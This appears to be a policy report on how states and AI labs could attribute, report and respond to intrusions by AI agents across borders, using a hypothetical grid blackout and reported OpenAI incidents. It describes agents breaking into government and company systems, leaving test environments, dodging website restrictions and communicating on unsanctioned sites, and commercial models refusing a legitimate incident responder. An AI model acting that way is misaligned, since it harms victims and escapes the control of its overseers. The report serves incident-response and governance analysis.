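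Matching records are less conclusive about what the agent was told to do. If A's government had secretly ordered the power cut and the lab had carried it out, the lab could truthfully confirm that the agent was its own, hand over genuine logs of every command, and replace only the text of the task it gave the agent. Both the lab and its government would prefer an innocent explanation, so B would want someone independent to examine the original records.

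OpenAI allowed a limited examination of this kind after the Hugging Face intrusion. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They focused on the models' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and took no payment from the company. But OpenAI set the terms, as Nolan reports, and the review did not cover how the company had run its own investigation. The review was a useful check on what the models had done, though a foreign government with a damaged grid would probably want to choose its own examiners.

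Identifying whose system did it is harder with open-weight models, because the developer publishes the model's files and receives no record of what the model does on other people's computers. Hugging Face used one to analyse the attack after the commercial models it first tried refused, because their safety filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. It ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines so that it did not have to send the stolen credentials to another company. If an intruder ran GLM-5.2 the same way, Z.ai would have no record of it.

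Transluce's *Incident Investigations* already lists some such cases, in posts by volunteers from October 2026. One post describes agents that searched historical newspapers in five archives, with "model and operator unknown". Another describes GLM and other models that tried, apparently without success, to get around website restrictions while working on public tests. The volunteers could name those models, but knowing the name of a freely downloadable model does little to identify who was running it.

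Schneier, a security expert, predicted that if a Chinese company's model had broken into Hugging Face, the result would have been an international crisis. If the model were open-weight, the crisis could begin over a copy that someone in a third country had downloaded. B would have to look for that person much as police look for any hacker, by finding out who rented the server in C, how they paid and what remains on the disk.

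### Whether labs will identify themselves

The decisive records usually belong to the lab, so identification often depends on whether the lab is willing to produce evidence against itself. Critics have good grounds for doubting that labs will do this reliably. Nolan reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the German wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said it refused to answer. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unsanctioned communication, and that the company had concealed this for months.

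Labs have, however, come forward. OpenAI named itself one day after matching its evidence with Hugging Face's, and it told Australia about an intrusion that nobody there had noticed. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models left a test environment and broke into two websites and a security company's internal systems, according to SiliconANGLE. But how long labs took to come forward and the role outsiders played varied considerably.

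| Incident | Who raised it first | When OpenAI acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | 8 days after the intrusion ended |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | 83 days after the intrusion, by email to the agency |
| German wiki | Independent researchers and Reuters | At least 74 days after the main activity stopped |
| Canadian archive | Transluce | Still reviewing 114 days after the second attempt |

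The Medicare case is the best evidence that a lab will report an intrusion nobody else knows about. However, OpenAI sent its email from California on 9 September, five days after the wiki report and on the same day as Reuters' story about the other websites. Nothing shows that the publicity prompted the email, but the company had documented the intrusion weeks earlier, and by September it had reason to expect that outsiders would find more of its agents' activity. Two weeks later, Transluce researchers published evidence of attempts on another Australian agency, which they had found in the public records of a web security service. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) linked at least some of the activity on that service to OpenAI.

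No one can say how often labs keep silent, because intrusions that neither they nor their victims mention go uncounted. The known admissions also come from a few companies that the press watches closely. A government can reasonably believe a lab that comes forward with matching records, but it would be unwise to assume that one will.

B can improve its chances by announcing early that an AI agent seems to have been involved, with enough detail for labs to search their records. It should withhold some details, such as which credentials the intruder took, so it can check any lab's answer against them. An announcement will do little good if the lab has decided to stay quiet or the operator was using a downloaded model, and B would then have to start from the rented server in C.

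## When a lab must report an incident, and to whom

A government that cannot identify an intruder from its own logs needs the lab to report the incident, and a law could require it to. No law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents. They acknowledged that reporting was at their discretion, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

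### Three separate duties

"Incident reporting" can mean any of three things:

- A victim tells its own regulator that somebody has broken into its systems.
- A lab tells a regulator that its model has caused an incident.
- A lab, or its home state, warns the foreign state whose systems the agent entered.

Governments have the most experience with rules that require victims to report. HSF Kramer, a law firm, notes that these rules apply unchanged when the intruder is an AI agent, because they depend on the security failure and its effects, regardless of who caused it. Under EU and British data protection law, for example, an organisation generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it, and can send the details later. But a victim cannot report a breach it has not noticed, and Services Australia noticed nothing for almost twelve weeks.

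By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted laws requiring labs to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

There is almost no legal duty to warn a foreign state that an incident has harmed it. In the EU, national authorities must inform other member states affected by a serious cyber incident, but they can do so only once a victim has reported it, and the duty doesn't extend to countries outside the EU. Elsewhere, a lab that has told its own regulator has usually met its legal obligations, even if the victim's government is still unaware of the incident.

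### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive (EU) | Operators of important services, to a national authority or response team | A significant incident in their own systems | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report in one month | In force through national laws |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
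| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Providers of high-risk systems, to the authority where the incident happened | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Doubtful, because the EU has postponed some high-risk rules |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models, to the state | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
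| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | Developers of frontier models, to the state | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | From the beginning of 2027 |

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out, and no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws.

The definitions matter more than the deadlines. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers four kinds of result: death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition is narrower. It covers death or injury after somebody steals a model or its developer loses control of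 it, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than US$1 billion in property damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that only the last of California's categories requires no actual harm.

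The Medicare breach does not obviously meet either definition, and the grid case might not either. Power returns after six hours, so the lab's lawyers could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. The loss of US$300 million is less than a third of California's threshold, and much of it would be lost business, which is not clearly damage to property. The lab's duty to report would be much clearer if the blackout had injured someone, such as a driver at a dead traffic light. But that injury would be in B, and the lab would have to hear about it and connect it to its agent.

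Article 73 would probably not help B even if it applied in full. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. A system sold to control a power grid can qualify, but a general-purpose agent does not become high-risk by breaking into one. Article 55 fits better, but a lab could dispute whether it covers an experimental model that the lab has never put on the market, like the one in the Medicare case.

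The EU is already testing Article 55 on the Hugging Face intrusion. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, since it caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

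The European and American laws require the developer to report an incident, though an outside tester may be the first to know and may hold the logs. Fischer and Presta recount that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and that Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

A reporting deadline would have brought Australia's warning forward, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew of the intrusion. If the deadline had been counted from 12 August, when OpenAI had documented the intrusion, Australia would have received the warning 26 days earlier under a 72-hour limit and 14 days earlier under a 15-day limit.

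### Australia's proposals and OpenAI's promise

Australia wants labs to report more kinds of incident. The rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer did not intend) and for cyber incidents involving agents. If parliament adopted that wording, a lab would have to report a break-in like the Medicare one even if the break-in did no harm. Prime Minister Albanese went further and said that reporting would be mandatory. But the government does not plan to introduce the bill until 2027, and it has not yet set a reporting deadline.

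The review also recommended exploring protections for developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses, "analogous to existing Limited Use protections", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. Under those protections, when a company tells Australia's cyber agencies about an attack, the government may use the information to respond but generally not to penalise the company. A parliamentary inquiry recommended a more intrusive method, placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

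If Australia requires foreign labs to report incidents to its regulator, those reports will also warn Australia when it is the harmed state. Such a law is probably the quickest way to create a duty to warn, because it needs no treaty. It works best for countries where labs want to do business. A small state with no AI regulator and few paying customers could have much more trouble enforcing the same law.

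On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misaligned behaviour by its models. It also published six reports on such behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. Researchers and policymakers will learn more from such reports than they did before, but the framework is voluntary and a harmed state cannot enforce it. When OpenAI published the framework, the Australian public still did not know about the Medicare breach.

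### When an incident needs an international response

Reporting laws mostly specify when one company must report an incident to one authority. Gomez, Ball and colleagues ask when an incident needs a response from more than one country. They propose eight criteria for an assessor to work through in order. The result is escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which shares information or offers support; or no action. The criteria are well suited to accidents because they leave out intent. Gomez, Ball and colleagues exclude it because responders can rarely establish it early, and because health authorities already notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak whether or not it was deliberate.

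| Criterion | Medicare case | Grid case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Yes, once OpenAI came forward | B cannot tell at first |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Yes; the proposal excludes no field | Yes |
| 3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a dangerous model, or has its developer lost control? | Unclear on control | Unclear on control |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Yes, with hindsight | Unknown |
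| 5. Is the harm severe? | No | Probably |
| 6. Must countries cooperate to contain it or warn others? | Perhaps, as part of a pattern | Yes, if the agent may still be running |
| 7. Does irreversible harm affect other countries? | No | Probably not |
| 8. Was it a near miss that reveals a wider risk? | Yes | Not needed if an earlier answer leads to escalation |
| Result | An alert, perhaps escalation | Escalation |

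The results are sensible, but some of the answers behind them are debatable. The third criterion leads to immediate escalation if a developer lacks "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" a system. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agent in June, but it didn't know there was anything to stop. It had control if being able to stop the agent is enough. But if a developer must also know what the agent is doing, almost every unnoticed intrusion would require an international response, which is too many.

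Under the criterion on patterns, assessors look for a related incident within about 30 days if the two share a technical cause such as the same model, 60 days if they share a type of use, and 90 days if different models show the same behaviour. The attempt on the US Department of Education's website came two days before the Medicare breach, and the Hugging Face intrusion came within a month after it. Together, these incidents make a better case for warning other countries than the Medicare breach does alone. But in June OpenAI had not looked for related incidents, and nobody outside the company could have connected them.

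It is also unclear who should apply the criteria, since neither the lab nor B sees both the cause and the harm. Each would need the other's information to finish the assessment, but the assessment is supposed to decide whether they should be in contact at all. Gomez and Machado recognise this problem in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, so they want a few kinds of incident to trigger escalation before anyone confirms harm. Their list does not include unauthorised entry into another country's critical infrastructure. Adding it would settle the grid case much sooner, because the lab could act on its own logs without knowing about the blackout.

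### The nuclear precedent

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident puts the duty to warn on states. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. Soviet authorities did not publicly announce the accident for almost three days, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before they did.

Under the convention, a state must immediately notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the countries that a release of radioactive material affects or may affect. It must give the nature, time and place of the accident, then any available information that would help others limit the consequences. The duty also covers accidents at private facilities under the state's jurisdiction. Each party names a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

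A similar treaty for AI would clearly benefit B, because A would have to warn it without first accepting blame or settling whether the lab had been careless. B also would not have to rely on a company's goodwill. The dispute over due diligence includes whether general international law already obliges a state to warn others of a danger it knows about.

A might not know about the incident. Governments license nuclear reactors and require operators to report accidents, so a government normally hears of a serious one quickly. The US government has no comparable knowledge of what happens inside a lab's test environment. An AI treaty would therefore need national laws requiring labs to report incidents to their home states, with reporting triggers broad enough to include the grid case.

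A state that hides a large radiation release can also expect other countries to measure it, as Sweden did. Australia had no such measurement in June. The nuclear convention sets no penalty for late notice, so an AI treaty modelled on it would depend even more on the honesty of labs and their governments.

### Near misses and objections to wider reporting

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Airlines report near-collisions under a principle of learning without blame, and operators of dangerous industrial plants have similar rules. Gomez, Ball and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required near-miss reports as of April 2026. In the following months, OpenAI's agents did several things that might count as near misses, such as trying and failing to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

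One objection to requiring such reports is that near misses could be very numerous. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account that puts misaligned behaviour at frontier labs at tens of thousands of incidents. An office that received 20,000 reports a year would get about 55 a day, and Services Australia took almost 36 hours to act on a single email. This is a good reason to sort reports, but a weak one for not requiring urgent ones. A lab could telephone at once when its agent has entered someone else's system, and send a regular summary of failed attempts.

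Another objection is that a report may reveal a security flaw before anybody has fixed it. Australia's cyber security minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from about two and a half years to about 10 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*), so a leaked report could do damage the same day. If reports went only through the home state, A's intelligence agencies might also learn of a way into B's grid before B did. The lab should still tell the victim without delay, and give the technical details first to the victim and the maker of the faulty software. Until the flaw is fixed, it should tell regulators only what they need.

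The most serious objection is that reporting laws can discourage labs from looking for incidents, because a lab usually has to report only what it knows. OpenAI searched its old records at great expense, and what it found led to a parliamentary hearing and worldwide criticism. A competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers see most incidents at the earliest stage and have the least incentive to report them. Those facts equally support requiring labs to keep logs and search them.

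Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges developers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them, so a lab that chose not to look for them could be in breach. Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for failing to meet the Act's reporting obligations at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has also tried to make reporting less frightening. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

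Protection like Australia's Limited Use scheme would probably encourage more labs to search, but it needs a limit. The harmed state loses little if a lab is protected from fines for an incident it reports promptly. If the protection also prevented the lab's report from being used in a claim for damages, B would get its warning sooner but might find it harder to recover its US$300 million.

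## Channels between response teams and between governments

In the grid case, the lab knows nothing during the outage, so it has nothing to report. B's response team would have to start calling people abroad straight away, with little to go on except an address in C. It would probably call other response teams first.

### How response teams work together

Carnegie Mellon University set up the first response team in 1988, after a graduate student's experimental program spread further than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. Another outbreak the following year showed that teams had trouble coordinating, and in 1990 a group of them founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. FIRST now has more than 700 members, including national teams and teams from banks, universities and technology companies. A new team needs existing members to vouch for it. Once admitted,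 it gets a list of people who will usually answer, and regular chances to meet them.

Regional groups are smaller, and their members tend to know each other better. EU law requires every member state to have a response team and to take part in a network with the others. In the Asia-Pacific, APCERT has connected national and other teams since 2003 and runs a yearly drill. Many exchanges happen outside any network, between two teams that have worked together before.

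Tonga founded its national response team in 2016 and belongs to a Pacific network of such teams. When someone attacked its health system in 2025, partners it already knew were able to help quickly, Tonga's delegate said at the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, a cybersecurity forum that met in July 2026.

Teams mostly exchange three things:

- Indicators are traces that other teams can search for in their own logs, such as an intruder's network addresses or the fingerprint of a malicious file.
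- Information about flaws lets other teams close the same way in, ideally before anyone publishes the details.
- A takedown request asks the team in another country to get a harmful server switched off. That team usually has to pass the request to the company that hosts the server, which can suspend the customer for breaking its terms of service.

No team can compel a foreign team to do any of this, and many cannot give orders to hosting companies in their own country either. Under a voluntary UN norm, states should respond to requests for help, but in practice a team helps because it trusts the caller and expects to need help in return one day. This works well between friendly countries but is fragile otherwise. For example, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

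### The Traffic Light Protocol

A team will share more if it can control where the information goes next. FIRST maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that senders put on messages for this purpose.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use in the grid case |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who receive it directly | The stolen login, which B withholds to test a lab's answer |
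| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation, where people need to know | Details of the grid company's control software |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know | The address in C and the times of connection |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | A warning to other grid operators |
| CLEAR | Anyone | B's announcement that an AI agent seems to have been involved |

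The labels also depend on trust, and a team that leaks a RED message will probably receive fewer such messages. They are not a legal secrecy classification, and FIRST states that they do not override freedom of information laws.

A cautious label could also slow B down. If B's team sends the address and times to A's team under AMBER+STRICT, A's team is not allowed to forward them to the lab, even though only the lab can check them against its records. Under plain AMBER, A's team would have to decide whether the lab counts as a client. B should state in the message that A's team may share it with any lab that might be involved.

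### The UN's directory of contacts

A team that has never dealt with the country it wants to reach can use the UN's Global Points of Contact Directory, which lists diplomatic and technical contacts named by participating states. According to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*, the directory is one of eight confidence-building measures (steps to keep states from misreading each other) that governments developed between 2022 and 2024.

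The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs invited states to nominate contacts in January 2024. Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* reported that 92 had done so by 9 May, just under half of the UN's members. The number has almost certainly grown. A later Digital Watch report, *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*, described it only as "most states". Participation is voluntary, so B can't assume that A or C has nominated a contact.

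The UN tests the directory with "pings", messages that a contact only has to answer. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reported that a few regional organisations already used such tests to measure response times. It advised those who maintain a directory to ask states for updates regularly, because contact details go out of date. Pings test whether a contact responds, but a diplomat who answers quickly may still not know whom to call at an AI lab.

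Little public evidence shows what happens when a state uses the directory in a real incident. At the July session, Ireland's delegate asked states to use it in good faith and spoke of learning from its use, which suggests that some have tried. Argentina's delegate said that connectivity tests would not be enough, because states also needed the confidence to use the directory in an incident. According to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account of the session, Russia also wants changes, along with binding treaties on information security.

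Vanuatu supports the directory, but its delegate asked for clear guidance on which channel serves which purpose. Her government also has to staff regional arrangements, links between response teams, and a round-the-clock network for cybercrime cases under a new UN convention, much like the police network under the older Budapest Convention. Often "the same handful of officials" run all of them. A report of an AI agent's accidental intrusion could plausibly go through any of these channels, so a small state may get four messages about one incident, or none if each sender assumes another has called.

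### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI labs, have agreed to set up their own channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty.

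Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese government used almost the same sentence but kept the word AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

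Neither government has published much else. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Bessent said the channel was for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but he gave no start date and did not explain how they would handle alerts (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, he publicised a different result, an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

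The two sides may not have the same incidents in mind. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, connects the agreement with a CNN report about a near miss in spring 2026. A US military analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear parts to Iran, and US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. Neither government has made this connection. The commentary also describes as unsettled whether one side alone may decide what counts as a serious national security threat.

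If A and B were the United States and China, the channel might be valuable in the grid case. A power cut that seems to come from the other country could lead a government to prepare for war, and an early message that A was investigating and had ordered no attack could delay those preparations. The message would be better than silence, even though B would have good reason to doubt it. The two armed forces have a separate working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026).

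The channel would be less useful for giving notice, because A doesn't know about the lab's test. It also doesn't help third countries. Australia could not have used it in the Medicare case, and OpenAI's search for a statistic about skin medicines would hardly have met the threshold.

### The grid case, hour by hour

Suppose the power fails at noon in B, when it is 2am in A, and people answer their phones when called. The times below are invented.

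| Time after the failure | What B does | What happens abroad |
|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | The grid company's engineers take manual control and call B's response team | Nobody knows |
| Hour 1 | The team finds an operator's login in use from an address in C, cancels it and cuts remote access | Nobody knows |
| Hour 2 | It calls C's response team and asks it to have the server's contents preserved and the server disconnected | C's team finds the hosting company and passes on the request |
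| Hour 3 | It sends indicators to other teams in its region | The hosting company copies the disk, suspends the server and reports that the customer is a lab in A |
| Hour 4 | It calls A's response team | A's duty officer looks for someone to wake at the lab |
| Hour 5 | B's foreign ministry contacts A's through the UN directory | A's diplomats ask A's response team what is going on |
| Hour 6 | Power returns | The lab's on-call engineer starts to check which tests are running |

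The most useful step is for B's team to cancel the login and cut remote access in the first hour, which needs no foreign help. The agent can then no longer operate the switches unless it has another way in. B might be slower if its energy companies have no specialist team to call. Ghana told the United Nations that four of its sectors had their own response teams and that one for energy was still planned.

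Hour 3 is the least certain. A hosting company may refuse to name a customer without a request from the police, so B could wait days or weeks. The company may also switch off the server before copying what is in its memory, which would stop the harm but lose evidence. The lab could learn of the problem sooner from the hosting company than from any government, because hosting companies normally notify customers they suspend. Someone at the lab would still have to read the notice and work out why the server was shut off.

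A's response team can telephone the lab, pass on the indicators and press for an answer, but it generally has no authority to enter the lab or order a test to stop, which B might not expect. A's government might be able to use an emergency power or go to court, but it would first have to establish that the lab's agent was responsible, and at this stage its only evidence is a statement from a hosting company in C.

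### Who can stop the agent

B can shut the agent out of the grid, and the hosting company can switch off one server, but neither can be sure that the agent has stopped. The model may be running on the lab's own computers and using the server in C only to send commands, and it may have accounts elsewhere, as OpenAI's models did during the Hugging Face intrusion. Only the lab can end the whole test, cancel every key the agent held and confirm that nothing is still running.

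However, the lab may not belong to any of these networks. FIRST admits companies, but no rule requires a lab to join. The UN directory lists contacts for states, and the US–China channel connects two governments. B's request therefore depends on whether a duty officer in A has the right telephone number for the lab.

This would be easy to fix. A's response team could keep a list of people at each lab who are on call at all hours and have the authority to stop a test. It could regularly check that they respond, as the UN does with its contacts. Their authority matters as much as having their phone numbers, and so does their willingness to use it. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, saw no need to stop the ExploitGym run of 27 June.

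Labs also need phone numbers for foreign response teams. In the Medicare case, OpenAI wrote to one agency's public inbox, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which houses the country's national response team, heard about the incident five days later. The Directorate was already interested in such incidents and had published advice about the Hugging Face intrusion on 24 July (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), but it did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government server five weeks earlier. If OpenAI had called the Directorate in August, the message would have reached people whose job is to act on it.

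### Defences that act by themselves

All these channels depend on people answering telephones, and an agent can carry out dozens of steps in the time it takes to dial. Yazdinejad and colleagues call this mismatch a "governance latency gap". In their example, a power grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent failures from spreading, while approval procedures take minutes or longer. One response is to let defensive software act without waiting for a human. Yazdinejad and colleagues acknowledge that most defences in use today follow predefined rules, and that systems free to choose their own response remain largely conceptual.

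The argument for speed is convincing for actions inside B's own grid. For generations, electrical protection equipment has disconnected faulty lines without human approval, and isolating a suspect part of a network is a similar precaution. The argument is much weaker for actions that affect other countries. B's team doesn't need to act in C within milliseconds. By the time it has traced the login to C, the damage is done, and a person has time to decide whether to ask for help or do something more drastic.

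A defence can affect other countries even if B acts only within its own network. If B's grid shares power lines with a neighbour, isolating a substation may disturb the neighbour's supply. Blocking a range of foreign addresses may cut off innocent customers who share the agent's hosting company. Defences that feed an intruder false information could also mislead someone else's systems. The most dangerous step would be to break into the server in C to stop the agent at its source, because C might reasonably treat B as the attacker.

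Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that a foreign government may read such an automatic action as hostile, and that it could change the situation before diplomats can talk. Automated systems on both sides could make this worse. An agent that treats a block as an obstacle will look for another route, and the defence will respond by blocking more. The understanding between Trump and Xi about human involvement would not help, because it concerns military decisions and a power company usually runs its own defences.

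One proposal includes four safeguards. An operator should write down in advance what its software may do alone, for how long and to which equipment, with safety-critical controls off limits except under emergency authority. The software should hand over to a human when it crosses a set threshold. It should also keep tamper-resistant records that outsiders can check. Operators should agree beforehand with their neighbours on how to notify one another of automatic actions that may affect them.

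Under this threshold, the software must restrict itself and call a human if it has acted for too long, its confidence is too low, the estimated risk is too high, or the effect on outsiders is too large. Suppose B's grid company requires at least 95 per cent confidence and lets its software block up to 100 foreign addresses. The software is 97 per cent confident that the login from C is hostile, so it blocks that one address. The agent then returns from another address at the same hosting company, and the software's next option is to block all 65,536 addresses in the range. Its confidence hasn't changed, but that block would exceed the 100-address limit, so a human has to decide.

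Counting addresses is a crude measure of harm, since one of them might belong to a hospital, but B's software can count addresses and can't reliably tell who uses them. The limit on outside effects is therefore the hardest of the four to set well, and it is also the one that matters most to C.

The Australian Signals Directorate likewise recommends detailed logs, a way to interrupt an agent, and human approval for high-impact actions. It also expects AI agents to help defenders greatly, which is compatible with these safeguards if agents act alone only where the effects are local and easy to reverse.

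Notification is the weakest of the four safeguards at present, because the notices would go to the same overstretched officials Vanuatu described. If software sent C's response team a message about every blocked address, the team would soon ignore the messages. B's operators would do better to notify C only of wide or lasting blocks, and to include a phone number for someone who can lift them.

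## What the UN norms of state behaviour ask

When state B asks C to disconnect a server, or asks A to find the lab, it may have no binding rule to cite. It can still cite eleven voluntary norms that the UN General Assembly has called on all states to follow. Governments wrote them with state hackers and criminals in mind, and some depend on words such as "knowingly" and "malicious", which fit an accident poorly. The norms also largely assume that the victim is the first to know about an intrusion, but in the Medicare case the lab knew first.

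### How the list came about

Since 2004, the General Assembly has set up six Groups of Governmental Experts on cybersecurity, according to Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* (2021). Each group was small, drew its members from selected states and worked by consensus. The fourth had members from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, and met for four separate weeks between July 2014 and June 2015. The eleven norms appear in its report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015).

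*The 2015 GGE Report* (Grigsby, 2015) noted that the US government had been promoting several of these norms, and that much of the other language in the UN experts' report came from earlier reports. China, Russia and four Central Asian states had proposed their own code of conduct, which the experts mentioned but did not adopt. The General Assembly then called by consensus on all member states to be guided by the experts' report. Most of the norms' authority comes from that call, since only 20 states had helped to write them.

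In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021), a later group of 25 states, this time including Australia, explained how to apply the norms but added no new ones. Both groups wrote about "ICTs", or information and communications technologies. Just Security argues that AI agents acting online are part of the ICT environment, so the norms apply to them. The norms do cover the technology, but each one is addressed to states and has its own conditions.

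Three of the eleven norms, on general cooperation, crime and terrorism, and human rights, are less relevant to an AI accident. The table covers the other eight.

| Norm | What a state should do | Does the wording reach an agent nobody directed? |
|---|---|---|
| (b) Caution | Consider all relevant information after an incident | Yes |
| (c) Territory | Not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts | Doubtful |
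| (f) Restraint | Not conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure | Almost never |
| (g) Protection | Protect its own critical infrastructure | Yes |
| (h) Assistance | Answer appropriate requests for help against malicious acts on critical infrastructure | Arguably |
| (i) Supply chain | Take reasonable steps to keep products secure and malicious tools from spreading | Partly |
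| (j) Vulnerabilities | Encourage people to report software flaws, and share remedies | Yes for the flaw, no for the break-in |
| (k) Response teams | Not harm other states' response teams or misuse its own | No, but it limits how the victim may reply |

### Caution before blaming a state

The caution norm covers any "ICT incident", regardless of who or what caused it. The UN experts' 2021 report lists what a victim state should weigh: the technical details, the scale and impact, the wider context, and what it learns from consulting the other states involved. The report also recommends that governments be able to judge whether an incident could happen again. This matters especially with AI, because a lab may run the same model thousands of times.

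Australia followed this norm in the Medicare case. Officials heard OpenAI's account before Prime Minister Albanese announced the breach, and he blamed the company, not the United States. This restraint was easy, however, because OpenAI had already admitted what its agent did. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese also described the intrusion in a speech at the UN.

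B would find it much harder. Its first evidence is an address in C, and the experts wrote that an activity's origin in a state's territory "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute the activity to that state. They added that states should substantiate their accusations. B should therefore consult C and A before blaming either, though it can still tell the public that an AI agent seems to have been involved. But the norm sets no standard of proof and no waiting period, so a government with two million customers without power could consider all the evidence for ten minutes, accuse A, and maintain that it had complied.

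### What "knowingly" leaves out

The territory norm looks the most promising for a harmed state because it concerns what a government allows other people to do. According to the 2021 United Nations report, a state should take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and end a wrongful act coming from or passing through its territory once it is aware of the act or another state notifies it in good faith. It is not expected to monitor everything that happens on its networks. So as long as A is unaware of the lab's agent, it meets this norm, however careless the test was.

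The experts wrote that the victim should notify the state the activity is coming from, and that this state should acknowledge receipt and help to establish what happened. They also wrote that acknowledging a notice does not mean agreeing with it, and that receiving one does not make a state responsible. A duty officer in the notified state can therefore reply at once, without first asking a lawyer whether replying would admit responsibility.

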